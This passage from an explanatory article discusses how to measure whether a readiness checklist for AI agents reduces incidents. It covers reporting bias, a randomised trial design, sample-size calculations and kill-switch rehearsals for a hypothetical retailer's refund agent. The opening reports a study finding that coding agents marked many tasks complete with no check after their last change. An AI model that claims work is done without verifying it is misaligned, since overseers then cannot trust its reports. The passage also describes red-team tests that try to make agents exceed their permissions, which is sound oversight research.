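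AI agents can create the same problem if they fill in the records. Khan and K S examined 322 tasks that coding agents had marked complete after changing code. In 186 of these (57.8%), they found no test or other check between the last change and the completion mark. Their automated classifier makes some mistakes, and a task without a check may still have been done correctly. But if the retailer let an agent complete its readiness checklist, the retailer would need separate evidence that the ticked items had been done.

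#### Better logging raises the number of incidents

Suppose the refund agent makes 24 wrong refunds a day and the retailer learns of two from complaints. New controls then cut the errors to 12 a day, and better logs help staff find nine of them. Recorded errors rise from two to nine a day even though actual errors have halved.

This effect biases Kiteworks' figures in the opposite direction from the first. Organisations with more controls should notice more incidents, so the real difference between the groups may be larger than 91% to 34%. The survey measured neither effect, so nobody can tell which is stronger.

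### What a sound study would look like

Random assignment would keep careful organisations from being concentrated in the group that uses the checklist. Researchers could recruit organisations that are about to deploy agents, give half of them the checklist and help carrying it out, and let the others continue their usual practice for a year. Both groups would keep basic protections such as spending limits. To avoid denying anyone a useful safeguard, researchers could use the Norwegian design, in which every participant eventually receives the checklist, at a randomly chosen time.

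The researchers would also have to test the controls. An assessor could try to make each agent exceed its permissions and ask staff, without warning, to stop it. If the checklist then had no effect on incidents, these tests would show whether the controls had failed or the organisations had never put them in place.

Researchers should count incidents the same way in both groups, preferably with a method that does not depend on the logs the checklist introduces. Outside reviewers could examine a random sample of each agent's actions, together with payment records and complaints. The reviewers should not know which group an organisation belongs to. Researchers should define an incident in advance, for example as a loss above $1,000, exposure of personal data or an outage of more than an hour.

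Suppose 10% of deployments normally have such an incident in a year, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 5%. They want an 80% chance of detecting it if it exists, and accept a 5% chance of a false positive. A standard formula gives the number of deployments needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

In a study of that size, about 43 deployments in the comparison group would have an incident, compared with 21 or 22 in the checklist group. The number of deployments needed grows quickly if conditions are less favourable.

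| Situation | Deployments needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Incidents fall from 10% to 5% | About 430 |
| The same, but each organisation contributes ten similar deployments | About 625 |
| Half the organisations tick the list without doing the work, so incidents fall only to 7.5% | About 2,000 |
| Incidents are rarer and fall from 2% to 1% | About 2,300 |

The second row is higher because ten agents in one company share staff, systems and habits, so they provide less information than ten agents in separate companies. The calculation assumes a correlation of 0.05 between deployments in the same organisation. The third row accounts for false ticks. If half the participants only pretend to use the checklist, the study needs nearly five times as many deployments.

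An insurer, a large agent platform or a government introducing agents across many departments might be able to run this trial, but a single company could not. An insurer would have the advantage of recording claims the same way for every customer. If random assignment is impossible, a department-by-department introduction with a comparison group would still be better than a survey.

The hypothetical retailer could run a smaller experiment on one control, testing whether requiring a matching delivery record before payment reduces wrong refunds from 2% to 1%. It could apply the new rule to a random half of tickets and have staff check every decision without knowing which rule applied. It would need about 2,300 tickets in each half, which the agent handles in four days, and about 154 hours of staff time at two minutes a ticket.

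An experiment on everyday tickets would reveal little about a kill switch, because the fault the switch is meant to stop might not occur for years. To test the switch, the retailer would have to introduce the fault in a test system, as in the stop rehearsals, and compare how much money the agent pays out under each stopping procedure. Twenty rehearsals, with the procedure chosen at random each time, could show which procedure limits the loss better, but not how often the retailer will need to use it.
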